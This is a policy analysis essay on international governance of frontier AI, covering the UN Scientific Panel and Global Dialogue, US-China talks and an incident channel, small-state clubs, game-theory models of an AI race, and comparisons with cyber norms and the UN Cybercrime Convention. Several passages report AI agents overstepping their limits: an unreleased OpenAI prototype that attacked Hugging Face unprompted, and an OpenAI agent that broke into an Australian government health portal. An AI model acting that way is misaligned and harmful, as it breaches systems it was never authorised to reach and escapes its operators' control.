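According to the September press release of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the UN neither reviews nor approves the Panel's findings, and the secretariat does not direct its scientific work. This answers the question of whether states could filter the Panel's work, though the release was not a direct reply to those who had asked. The release does not cover donors' terms, members' interests or how the Panel resolves disagreements. Those gaps would be easy to close, and a government looking for a reason to reject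 an unwelcome finding will use them if they stay open.

### Work between the sessions

Two days of speeches a year won't produce common definitions, so supporters of this view care most about the months between sessions. Camelli and de Mooij proposed a 24-month process: six months to agree on the scope, a year of roundtables based mainly on the Panel's work, and six months to turn the results into a negotiated text for the General Assembly.

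In *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) wanted the Geneva session to end with a short list of workstreams, named people from different regions to run them, and a regular reporting cycle. They suggested borrowing from the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN members take turns answering questions about their human rights records. One permanent workstream would deal with catastrophic risk and could commission its own technical assessments, which would give governments of countries without AI companies a way to question AI companies' claims.

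These plans need money and a mandate, and the Dialogue is short of both. Camelli and de Mooij acknowledged that the UN had given it no new funds from the regular budget and that states had designed it as a forum without negotiations. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session. Even if the 24 months had begun when the Dialogue was launched in September 2025, they would end four months after that session.

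States have nevertheless given the second Dialogue, on 3 and 4 May 2027, a harder task than the first, which had to produce only a Co-Chairs' summary. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea to chair the second. They must hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings on priority areas", as de Mooij explained in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027.

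### From evidence to commitments

The theory is that shared evidence leads to shared priorities and then to commitments, and climate change is the obvious test. Governments set up the IPCC in 1988. It published its first assessment in 1990, the General Assembly opened treaty talks that December, and states adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in May 1992, which was quick by UN standards. But the Convention set no binding limits on any country's emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits only for rich countries, and it took effect in 2005 without the United States. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each state must submit a target, but it chooses the target itself and has no legal duty to meet it. Global carbon dioxide emissions are still far above their 1990 level. Shared evidence probably helped bring governments into negotiations, but it did much less to make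 them accept the cost of cutting emissions.

AI can also change a lot in four years. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, that length would grow more than a hundredfold in four years if the trend held. The Panel, which is collecting evidence on AI for governments, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence to make good decisions but may get it too late to act on it. This is an argument against waiting for the evidence to be complete.

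The strongest objection to building shared understanding first is that talks can take the place of commitments for years. A government that wants no limits can attend every session, praise the science, ask for another report, and still look cooperative. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a post on the Global Network Initiative's blog, Aneja and Gupta (2026) saw merit in the Geneva process, where more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. But they argued that researchers and civil society groups had documented many of the harms long before, and that the Dialogue has no legal authority to turn discussion into enforceable commitments.

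Supporters reply that shared evidence stops governments from using ignorance as an excuse. When the Panel launched its report, Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know", and told governments not to wait, according to UN News (2026). States that are ready for treaty talks can start them in any forum and use the Panel's definitions there. Aneja and Gupta offer a sensible way to combine discussion with binding rules. They say the Dialogue should separate questions that need more discussion from harms that are already well documented, and press for mandatory disclosure and enforceable red lines on those harms.

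This division of labour works well for something like deepfake abuse. Loss of control is a harder case, because the evidence is newer and experts still disagree about how serious the danger is. More study could therefore change minds, but this is also where delay could do the most harm. The reply shows that the Dialogue can be useful, but not that it will be useful in time, and a government that loses one excuse can usually find another. Building understanding first is a reasonable plan only if the work has deadlines.

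### What to look for by May 2027

The second Dialogue will give some evidence for or against this view. The view would gain support if governments, and not just the two chairs, agreed on a text that named loss of control or the testing of frontier models as a priority. The text should also define its main terms and assign someone a task with a deadline, such as drafting a common format for incident reports before the September review. If the United States and China both let such a text pass, that would matter more than its exact wording.

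This view would look weaker if the session produced only another Co-Chairs' summary, or an agreed text that put capacity-building and child safety first and barely mentioned frontier AI. The second outcome is a real possibility, because governments ranked capacity-building first in 2026 and child protection stood out among the themes in the first Co-Chairs' summary. The consultations could continue until September, so an unfinished text in May would not settle the matter, but no draft at all would be a bad sign. A decision to hold a third Dialogue would prove little.

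## The case for starting with the few states that build frontier AI

Any text that governments agree on in May 2027 will do little about frontier AI unless the United States and China act on it. The United States accounts for roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China for roughly 15%, according to Scientific Panel figures that Tanner and colleagues cite. Some people conclude that these two governments, perhaps with a few others, should agree on the first rules and bring in everyone else later.

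### Why fewer parties might do better

Two governments could in principle regulate nine-tenths of that computing power under their own laws, far more than any other pair of states could. They would still miss some of what their companies do. For example, Chinese companies can rent computing power in data centres abroad, although the US Commerce Department moved to restrict this in November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

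Bargaining is also easier with fewer parties. If each government had a 99% chance of accepting a given text and decided independently, two governments would both accept it 98% of the time, but all 193 UN members would do so only about 14% of the time. Real governments negotiate in blocs and dislike being the lone objector, so the true gap is smaller. Having fewer parties also helps less if the United States or China is the main obstacle, because either can block a bilateral text just as it can block consensus at the UN.

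Secrecy is another reason to keep the group small. Inspectors of frontier AI would see company secrets and sensitive test questions, and each additional government could leak them. This argument makes sense for a group of allies, but the United States and China mostly want to keep these secrets from each other. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software, and it set up a project to help organisations defend themselves. MacCarthy and Schonander wrote in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) that the project grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and that Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

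A small group could also give outsiders a reason to join. In 2023 the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. Its members would agree on standards for AI, and the organisation would check whether each country's regulator enforced them. Members could refuse to sell advanced chips to uncertified countries, or to buy products made with those countries' AI.

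Something similar has worked against money laundering. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989. The task force has about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards, partly because banks are wary of countries on its blacklist. The standards are not a treaty, but members inspect one another's compliance. An AI club would need both the United States and China, though, because if China stayed out, it could sell chips and models to every country the club turned away.

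### How much to ask of Washington and Beijing

People who favour talks between the two governments disagree about what the talks should produce. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, wants agreements that place "some constraints" on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. The uneven wording suggests one reason China might refuse. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, wants the two governments to set up a crisis mechanism and define red lines on matters such as cyber operations, biosecurity and model theft.

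MacCarthy and Schonander think even Triolo expects too much. They want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and compare how they test models and reduce risks, without negotiating. Each side would act in "parallel", doing what it already thinks wise and telling the other about it. Their example is the 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, in which neither leader made his restraint depend on the other's.

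Parallel policies don't need verification, because neither side relies on the other's compliance. They would probably be enough to keep AI away from terrorists who want to make a virus, since both governments want that anyway. They don't help when each side would slow down only if the other did too, because then the two sides need an agreement and a way to verify it. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that red lines might come eventually, after the two sides have built some trust.

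They would also keep export controls out of the talks and avoid pressing China to restrict open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Nearly all of China's models are open-source, and Beijing would see such pressure as an attempt to hold it back. This is sensible diplomacy, but publishing a model is also the quickest way to spread a dangerous capability beyond the two countries. If the two governments don't discuss open-source models, they can't credibly tell everyone else that a deal between them is enough.

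Supporters of this approach share the Trump administration's scepticism of the UN, but their positions differ from the administration's. Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that he rejects any "globalist scheme to control" AI and won't "stifle" its growth, Arab News reported. He objects to the controls themselves, whereas McGuire wants them. MacCarthy and Schonander are closer to the administration because they want any future global forum to stay "rigidly non-regulatory", but they also want governments to work together to reduce the risks.

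### What the US-China talks have produced

The United States and China held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in Woodside, California, in 2023. A second meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that, according to four people who attended, the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical worry and turned the conversation to American export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander blame a mismatch between the delegations, because the Americans had sent technical experts and the Chinese had sent political and foreign policy officials, though both accounts may be right.

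Biden and Xi still agreed on their statement on nuclear weapons that November. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, urged the incoming Trump team to keep the talks going, but he told the Los Angeles Times that the team "didn't seem particularly interested". The announcement of Mythos changed that. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a new dialogue, and officials held its first session during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

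On 25 September the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a separate channel for the two governments to tell each other about incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day but called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

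The incident channel is the most concrete result so far, but Triolo explained in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a domestic system that makes its big AI companies report serious incidents. Even a perfect channel would not have carried a warning during the July attack, because OpenAI had not yet noticed the attack.

The governments would then need to agree on which incidents count. Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would likely be a trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The attack on Hugging Face would have counted under Triolo's criterion but probably not under Chan's.

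In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the US side of the talks, said he also expected the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted "no illusions" about their differences. A week later, there was still no public information about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

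Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination on AI's safety risks and for humans to stay in control.

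Bessent then said the leaders had agreed that AI should never take major military action on its own. This could be important, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that neither government put it in any written statement after the talks. Outsiders therefore can't tell what "major" covers, or even whether Xi would describe the agreement the same way.

By the end of November there was no public sign that the incident channel was running. The two leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that unless each country has agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise follow-up, the leaders' endorsement gives them "a channel rather than a process".

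### The G7, the G20, the summits and the safety institutes

The other small groups have wider membership and have done less about frontier AI. At their June 2026 summit in Évian, France, the G7 leaders invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies to lunch, and adopted nine declarations. Tanner and colleagues single out the one on protecting children online, which covers age-appropriate chatbots and action against AI-generated abuse images. The leaders also discussed sharing information about incidents, but their texts did not mention the G7's own Hiroshima AI Process, under which companies voluntarily report how they manage the risks of advanced AI.

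The G20 may be a better fit because both the United States and China belong to it. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council in September that AI would be at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News. So far this is only a promise about the agenda.

The AI summits show that small groups don't necessarily stay small or keep to their subject. The summits began as a fairly small meeting about frontier safety. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Later hosts in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi broadened the subject, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris statement in 2025.

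Government experts may get further than the leaders. In November 2024 several governments, not including China, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to share research and develop common ways of testing advanced models. The American institute has voluntary agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, so the network includes people who have examined frontier systems. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release and expressly rules out compulsory licensing.

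### Two rival groupings

The United States and China have each built a coalition. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it. Chinese officials describe it as a way for countries to cooperate on innovation, and its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. China's AI partners at the conference came mainly from the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

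The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI equipment and rare earths. Ten signatories, including Germany, the Netherlands and the European Union, joined its declaration in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. At a meeting that month, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of AI-led growth. Washington is also planning a system to speed up shipments of chips and minerals, starting with Panama's ports.

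Neither coalition is mainly about catastrophic risk, and neither includes both leading powers. A country can take part in one and still work through the UN. El Salvador joined Pax Silica less than two weeks before its ambassador co-chaired the Geneva Dialogue.

| Arrangement | Does it bind anyone to limits on frontier AI? | Does anyone check? |
|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | No, the leaders have only announced them | No |
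| G7 at Évian | No, its declarations are political | No, companies may report on themselves |
| G20 under Britain, 2027 | Nothing agreed yet, and G20 declarations are political | Not yet |
| AI summits | No | No, companies report on their own pledges |
| Safety institute network | No | Members test models, mostly by agreement with developers, but nobody polices the members |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | No known limits, since the agreement founds an organisation | No known inspections |
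| Pax Silica | No, its declaration is non-binding | No, the planned tracking concerns shipments |

Small groups should reach agreements faster than the UN if the argument for them is right. They have been quicker to make announcements, but none has yet produced a binding or verifiable limit on frontier AI. The US-China talks are too new to be expected to have produced a treaty, but the G7 and the summits have had several years.

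### Outsiders, latecomers and the two leaders

A deal between two governments leaves out other countries that their AI systems can harm. Australia, for example, has said that an OpenAI agent broke into a government health data portal, VOA reported. If a channel connected only Washington and Beijing, China could learn of such an incident before Australia did. This seems fairly easy to fix, because the two governments could open the channel to other countries once it worked. MacCarthy and Schonander imagine their expert exchange growing into a wider network of regulators in the same way.

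Legitimacy is harder to add later, because the first members will have written the rules. According to Tanner and colleagues, some of the researchers and officials who met in July saw the Geneva Dialogue as the first real opportunity for Global South governments to shape AI governance. Those governments would lose much of that influence if they could only accept or reject terms that two powers had already settled. Defenders of small groups can answer that a poor country gains more from a rule that the leading powers obey than from one it helped write but they ignore. This is a fair answer if the rule reduces the danger and doesn't just protect the leading powers' position.

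A small-group agreement would also not bind states that catch up after it is signed. The certification club would deny them chips and customers, but this threat weakens as more countries make their own chips. China is already doing so. Bessent said it had placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip it is allowed to buy, while it tries to build its own supply, though he thinks it is many years behind (reported by AsiaOne). Members would therefore have to win over the likely latecomers while they still had something to offer them.

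The two leaders could also fall out. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. That assurance doesn't cover the next president, and the previous dialogue lapsed when Trump took over from Biden. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) see new American chip controls, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington as threats to the present goodwill. The AI talks are particularly exposed to these threats because trade negotiators run them. Fudan University researchers expect this to pull the talks towards trade and export controls, the subject that derailed the Geneva meeting in 2024.

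Rivals sometimes keep talking when relations are bad, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over nuclear weapons, and Triolo thinks an incident channel could stay useful in tense periods. It would be more likely to if the two governments wrote down how it works and assigned permanent staff to run it. A UN negotiation on frontier AI would probably also stall if Washington and Beijing stopped cooperating, but the other 191 members could still work on a text.

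## How catastrophic AI risk differs from digital cooperation topics

The UN has often got 193 governments to agree on texts about digital technology, mostly through open meetings, voluntary commitments and patient negotiation. These methods have worked reasonably well on topics like internet access. Limiting frontier AI is a different problem in most of the ways that matter to negotiators, so the same methods can't be assumed to work.

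### Six differences

| | Digital cooperation | Catastrophic AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains from agreement | Nearly every country, and fairly soon | Every country, if the agreement prevents a disaster, but the leading developers pay first |
| Temptation to defect | Usually low, because a country that ignores a shared standard cuts itself off | High, because whoever continues while others stop pulls ahead |
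| Actors whose conduct matters | Thousands of companies and network operators in nearly every country | A few companies, mostly in two countries, but more as capability spreads |
| Secrecy | Low, because engineers publish the standards | High, because companies and governments guard their models and methods |
| Cost of one violation | Usually local and repairable | Possibly mass harm in many countries |
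| Speed of change | Years or decades | Months |

When a poor country connects its schools to the internet, richer countries gain customers and lose nothing. A limit on frontier AI would protect everyone, but American and Chinese companies would bear nearly all of the cost. Most governments could therefore vote for it with little to lose, while the United States and China, which matter most, would have a reason to refuse.

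Secrecy makes it easier to cheat on an AI safety agreement. Anyone can read the email standards and test whether a server follows them by sending it a message. People outside OpenAI could not have run a similar test on the unreleased prototype that attacked Hugging Face, because they did not know what it could do.

How much cheating an agreement can tolerate depends partly on the harm a violation causes. If a government breaks a promise to bring broadband to its villages, the villagers suffer, but the government can still lay the cables next year. A digital agreement that 90% of countries respect is a success, but an agreement to prevent AI from helping people engineer viruses might fail completely at that level of compliance, since one virus could cause a catastrophe.

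Digital forums have also had more time to work. Internet use rose from just over 15% of the world's population in 2005 to 74% in 2025, according to the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025). States scheduled their next full review of that progress for 2035. By contrast, at the pace the Scientific Panel reported, the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete will grow roughly three- to sixfold between the Geneva Dialogue and the New York session in May 2027.

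The smaller number of actors is the only difference that clearly makes AI the easier problem. Engineers published IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system, in 1998, but about half of Google's users still connect using the old version because thousands of network operators each had to switch. A limit on frontier AI could start with a handful of companies. This favours small-group agreements more than it favours the UN.

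A few digital topics look much more like the right-hand column. For example, governments hack one another in secret and gain from it. If the UN's methods had restrained state hacking, that would be good evidence that they could also restrain an AI race.

### Why talk can settle a standard but not a race

Simple game theory shows why temptation matters more than the other differences. Suppose countries A and B are each choosing a format for labelling AI-generated images. In each cell of the table below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are illustrative, and only their ranking matters.

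| Shared standard | B uses format X | B uses format Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses format X** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **A uses format Y** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

If the formats match, each country's software can read the other's labels and both get a payoff of 3. If A announces that it will use X, B has good reason to believe it and to choose X too. Switching alone would then cut a country's payoff from 3 to 1, so neither wants to switch and they don't need inspectors or penalties.

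Countries often prefer the format that their own companies designed. Suppose country A gets 4 and country B gets 2 if both use format X, and the reverse if both use format Y. They could argue for years over which to use, but the country that gives up its preferred format still gets 2, compared with 1 if it holds out. Talks can therefore still settle the matter, and a forum that brings everyone together helps.

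Suppose A and B are racing to build more capable AI, and each must decide whether to stop at some level of capability.

| Capability race | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A and B would both rather stop together, for a payoff of 3 each, than race, for 2 each. But if B stops, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by stopping. If B continues, A gets 2 by continuing and 0 by stopping. A does better by continuing in either case, and so does B, so they race. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Supporters of a treaty make the same argument about competing companies.

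In this situation, B learns nothing from A's promise to stop, because A gains if B believes it, whether or not A means it. Repeated meetings would not change this unless they changed the payoffs.

A treaty with penalties could change these payoffs. Suppose a party caught cheating loses 2 points, through sanctions or lost access to chips, and the chance of being caught is *p*. Cheating on a partner who has stopped then earns 4 − 2*p* points on average, and keeping the agreement earns 3. Cheating stops being worthwhile only if *p* is above one half. A smaller penalty would require a higher chance of detection, and if cheating can't be detected, no penalty is large enough to deter it.

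### When both sides fear losing control

In the example so far, each government sees its own AI as a prize. Suppose instead that each comes to believe it might lose control of its own systems if it continues, and subtracts 1.5 points for that risk. Continuing alone is now worth 2.5 points instead of 4, which is less than the 3 it would get if both stopped. But if the other side continues, continuing too is worth 0.5 points (2 minus 1.5), while stopping is still worth 0. Each government therefore does best by doing whatever the other does.

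This looks much more like the choice of a labelling format, and an agreement to stop could hold without penalties if each side had enough confidence in the other. If A thinks that B will stop with probability *q*, stopping gives A an average of 3*q*, and continuing gives it 2.5*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*). Stopping is better when *q* is above one half, so A only has to think that B is more likely to stop than not.

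Talk can help build that confidence, though less reliably here than with the standard. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that in games like this one, A would like B to stop even if A has decided to continue, so A would promise to stop either way. B has to look for other evidence, such as what A's officials believe about the danger and whether A has already slowed anything down to its own disadvantage.

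The size of the feared loss also matters. If it is below 1 point, the race is still a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 2, each government would stop racing regardless of what the other did, so they would hardly need an agreement. Diplomacy can help most when the loss is between 1 and 2 points.

Fear of an AI catastrophe gives a government a reason to stop racing only if it fears its own systems. If government A fears only the systems of its rival, B, it has a reason to want B to stop but no reason to stop itself, because it faces that danger whatever it does. A government that worries mainly about terrorists misusing AI will also keep racing. Both governments have to be afraid of their own systems, because if B isn't, it will continue, and then A does better by continuing too.

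The United States and China don't seem to be in that middle range yet. The two leaders' talk of "minimum guardrails" in November suggests some movement, but neither government has yet said it would give up a capability because it feared its own systems. The Scientific Panel could plausibly help more than a draft treaty, since its findings might change what both governments expect to gain or lose.

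Two-by-two tables leave out that companies make many of the decisions, that "stopping" can mean anything from a two-week pause to a permanent ban, and that each government can take small steps and watch what the other does. These complications probably make cooperation somewhat easier than the race table implies, because a small step risks less, but they don't make an unverified promise any more believable.

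### Open discussion and broad declarations

The Internet Governance Forum came out of a UN conference, the World Summit on the Information Society. In the summit's *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005), states gave the Forum "no oversight function" and made it a "neutral, non-duplicative and non-binding process", as CircleID, a website on internet policy, reported. The Forum is still run that way and describes itself as having "no negotiated outcome". Its 2025 meeting in Norway had 262 sessions and more than 9,435 registered participants, according to the Forum's *Draft IGF 2025 Summary* (2025).

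Its defenders consider this a strength. The DNS Research Federation, a British non-profit, argues that people speak candidly at the Forum because they aren't negotiating, and that discussions there have directly influenced legislation and new international bodies. That influence is believable but hard to prove, because attendees also discuss the same ideas elsewhere.

The Internet Governance Forum can work without making decisions because others make them. Engineers write the internet's technical standards in bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, and network operators adopt them voluntarily because they want to connect to everyone else, as the first payoff table shows. Frontier developers have no comparable reason to adopt a limit that their competitors ignore, so an AI forum on the same model could not rely on others to make the decisions.

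States went further in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, which they negotiated line by line. AI governance is the last of its five objectives. Besides setting up the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, states agreed to assess the risks and opportunities of AI, make their approaches to governing it compatible, help developing countries build capacity, and promote transparency, accountability and "robust human oversight". They also called on standards organisations to work together on AI standards that uphold safety.

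The Global Digital Compact sets no red lines or thresholds for dangerous AI capabilities. It does not require companies to test models or report incidents, and it does not discuss loss of control. States did make specific commitments elsewhere in the document, such as connecting every school to the internet by 2030. Unlike limits on frontier AI, connecting schools does not risk putting a country behind its competitors.

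The Assembly's twenty-year review of the World Summit, known as WSIS+20, ended with another consensus text on 17 December 2025. Four of its 127 paragraphs come under the heading of artificial intelligence. In one, states noted the Compact's approach, and in another they noted the work to set up the Panel and welcomed the Dialogue. The other two cover capacity-building, including a fellowship for government officials and a survey of the UN's existing training schemes. The closest the text comes to mentioning catastrophic risk is a line elsewhere about "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known".

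In the review, states encouraged partnerships that give developing countries access to open AI models, and listed such models among "digital public goods". This makes sense for countries that can't afford to train their own, but it is arguably in tension with the Scientific Panel's later warning about published weights. States did not specify in the review how capable a model would have to be before sharing it became a bad idea.

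The World Summit was always mainly about development, so it would be unfair to call WSIS+20 a failed safety agreement. States also used the review to make the Internet Governance Forum permanent, an achievement that came twenty years after they created it.

### Voluntary norms on state hacking

The UN's norms for state behavior in cyberspace are a much better test, because governments are tempted to break them and can do so in secret. In 2015, experts from 20 governments, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven voluntary norms. Under two of them, a state should not damage another country's critical infrastructure by hacking, or knowingly let hackers use its territory for internationally wrongful acts.

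On 23 December 2015, the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the experts' report. The same day, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged six Russian military intelligence officers over a series of attacks that included this one. Russia denies involvement.

The timing was a coincidence, since the hackers must have begun preparing months earlier. One attack does not prove that the norms are useless, but governments have continued to accuse one another of breaking into power, water and telephone networks, and the norms contain no way to establish who is right. Their main effect is probably to give a victim agreed words for its complaint.

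Diplomats then spent years discussing how to apply the norms. In the WSIS+20 text, the UN General Assembly took note of the final report of a working group that met from 2021 to 2025, and of a new permanent body, the Global Mechanism, which will continue the discussion. Norms that require powerful states to give something up have stayed voluntary for more than a decade.

### The UN Cybercrime Convention

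The strongest counterargument is that the UN recently produced a binding digital treaty. The General Assembly adopted the Convention against Cybercrime on 24 December 2024, about five years after deciding to open negotiations. Parties must criminalize certain acts, such as breaking into computer systems, and help one another investigate crimes and share electronic evidence.

According to the United Nations, 71 states and the European Union signed the treaty when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. By early December 2026, 96 countries had signed, according to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026). The United States has not signed. After the Hanoi ceremony, the State Department told The Record that it "continues to review the treaty".

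Signing the Hanoi Convention only signals that a state intends to join. The treaty takes effect 90 days after 40 states have ratified it, and so far only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have. In the spring of 2026, the political scientist Carl Thayer thought the treaty might reach 40 ratifications before the end of the year (VietnamPlus, *Hanoi Convention puts Vietnam at forefront of cybercrime fight*), but it will not.

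The three that did ratify attached conditions, listed in the United Nations' *Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité*. All three refused to let the International Court of Justice settle disputes about the treaty. Azerbaijan narrowed several offences, so that some apply only when the act causes serious harm. Vietnam declared that the treaty would not apply directly in its courts. Such reservations are ordinary for UN treaties, but similar ones in a frontier AI treaty might leave each country with a different limit.

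The Convention is nevertheless an achievement, since Western and Russian negotiators agreed on a text while their governments were on opposite sides of a war. Agreement was possible partly because the treaty mostly restrains criminals, not governments. A state that joins gives up no capability of its own, and it gains when another party hands over evidence about a fraudster. The incentives are therefore closer to those of a shared standard than to those of a race. Unlike this binding treaty, the UN's rules on its members' own hacking are voluntary.

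Applied to AI, the same pattern would favour a treaty criminalising the use of models to build biological weapons much more than a limit on what the leading developers may train.

The Convention would also have been little help with the attack on Hugging Face. Its definitions do not depend on the technology used, so it covers crimes committed with AI, but the offence of breaking into a system requires intent. A person who ordered an agent to break in would commit this offence, but nobody gave OpenAI's agents that order, so a prosecutor would have struggled to find anyone to charge.

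Governments will meet in January 2027 to consider negotiating a supplementary protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention, and some are already proposing to add more about AI. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes a Chinese proposal to criminalise deliberately spreading false information using AI, and a much longer Russian list that includes "extremism", offences about historical content and the criminal use of AI. The European Union, Britain, Norway and New Zealand have urged restraint. Britain, for example, wants proof of a gap in both the Convention and other existing agreements before anyone writes new offences.

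Governments can therefore take up AI quickly in a UN treaty process and still neglect frontier safety, because they bring the concerns they already have. For China and Russia, these include controlling online speech. Campaigners who want binding UN rules on AI would have to watch for this, but they may not be present at the negotiations. In January 2026, states failed to agree on how civil society and companies could take part in meetings of the Convention's parties, and Anjum and Abdalla report that outsiders have received little information from the informal talks held since.

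The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, opened an older cybercrime treaty, the Budapest Convention, in 2001. Countries from other continents joined later, including the United States. The Cybercrime Convention Committee's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties as of June 2026. The treaty is a decent precedent for starting with a smaller group, although reaching that membership took 25 years and neither Russia nor China has joined.

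### Safety topics that resemble digital cooperation

Some parts of AI safety, most clearly child safety, are much closer to internet standards than to an arms race, and the UN's record is a better guide there. No country falls behind in AI because its companies stop chatbots from encouraging children to harm themselves. A violation can be terrible for a family, but it doesn't threaten other countries, and governments can enforce the rules on companies that serve their own citizens. Tanner and colleagues reported that Guterres proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge at the Geneva Dialogue, a few weeks after the G7 leaders made commitments on the same subject.

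Even so, governments that share an aim may not accept the same text. When Qatar ratified the Cybercrime Convention, it opted out of the articles on child sexual abuse material, the grooming of children and the sharing of intimate images without consent. It said they conflicted with Islamic law and national values. Qatar presumably shares the aim of preventing child abuse but objected to how the articles define or limit the offences. Negotiators could accept such differences in a pledge on child safety, because a gap in one country's rules would do limited damage elsewhere.

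Agreeing on incident reporting is a little harder. If every country reports its AI failures, they can all avoid repeating them. But a country that reports alone looks careless, helps its rivals avoid the same mistakes, and may reveal what its best models can do. Countries are therefore somewhat tempted to keep quiet, but much less than they are tempted to keep building.

Aviation handles a similar problem fairly well. Under international rules, accident investigators look for causes so that others can prevent the next crash, and leave blame and liability to separate proceedings. An AI reporting system could likewise share technical lessons while keeping company names confidential. Diplomats could agree on a reporting format and the definition of an incident by talking, much as they would on a technical standard. Getting countries to report the most serious cases would be harder, since those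 would also be the most embarrassing and the most useful to a rival.

Shared testing standards mostly look like the first payoff table, because companies that sell in many countries would rather run one set of tests than twenty, and governments want scores they can compare. Tanner and colleagues report that at a July 2026 summit held by the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, a workshop discussed how to benchmark AI systems, and a Chinese government research institute invited organisations worldwide to pool their testing resources.

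A limit on test scores would be harder to agree on than the test itself. American and Chinese experts could agree to ask every frontier model the same questions about making a virus, and to score the answers the same way, without either country giving anything up. But once a high score obliges a developer to stop, each country has a reason to want a lenient test or to test a weaker version of its model. Some of the questions would also have to stay secret, whereas internet engineers are used to working openly. Negotiators could put the test method in one document and the limit in another, so that a long dispute over the limit doesn't delay agreement on the method.

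## What the Global Dialogue can adopt and how talks could become a treaty

The Global Dialogue could not adopt either of those two documents, whatever negotiators put into them. It is a discussion forum that "will not produce binding outputs", according to Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*. A treaty would have to come from elsewhere, though the Dialogue could supply some of the material.

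### The terms of resolution 79/325

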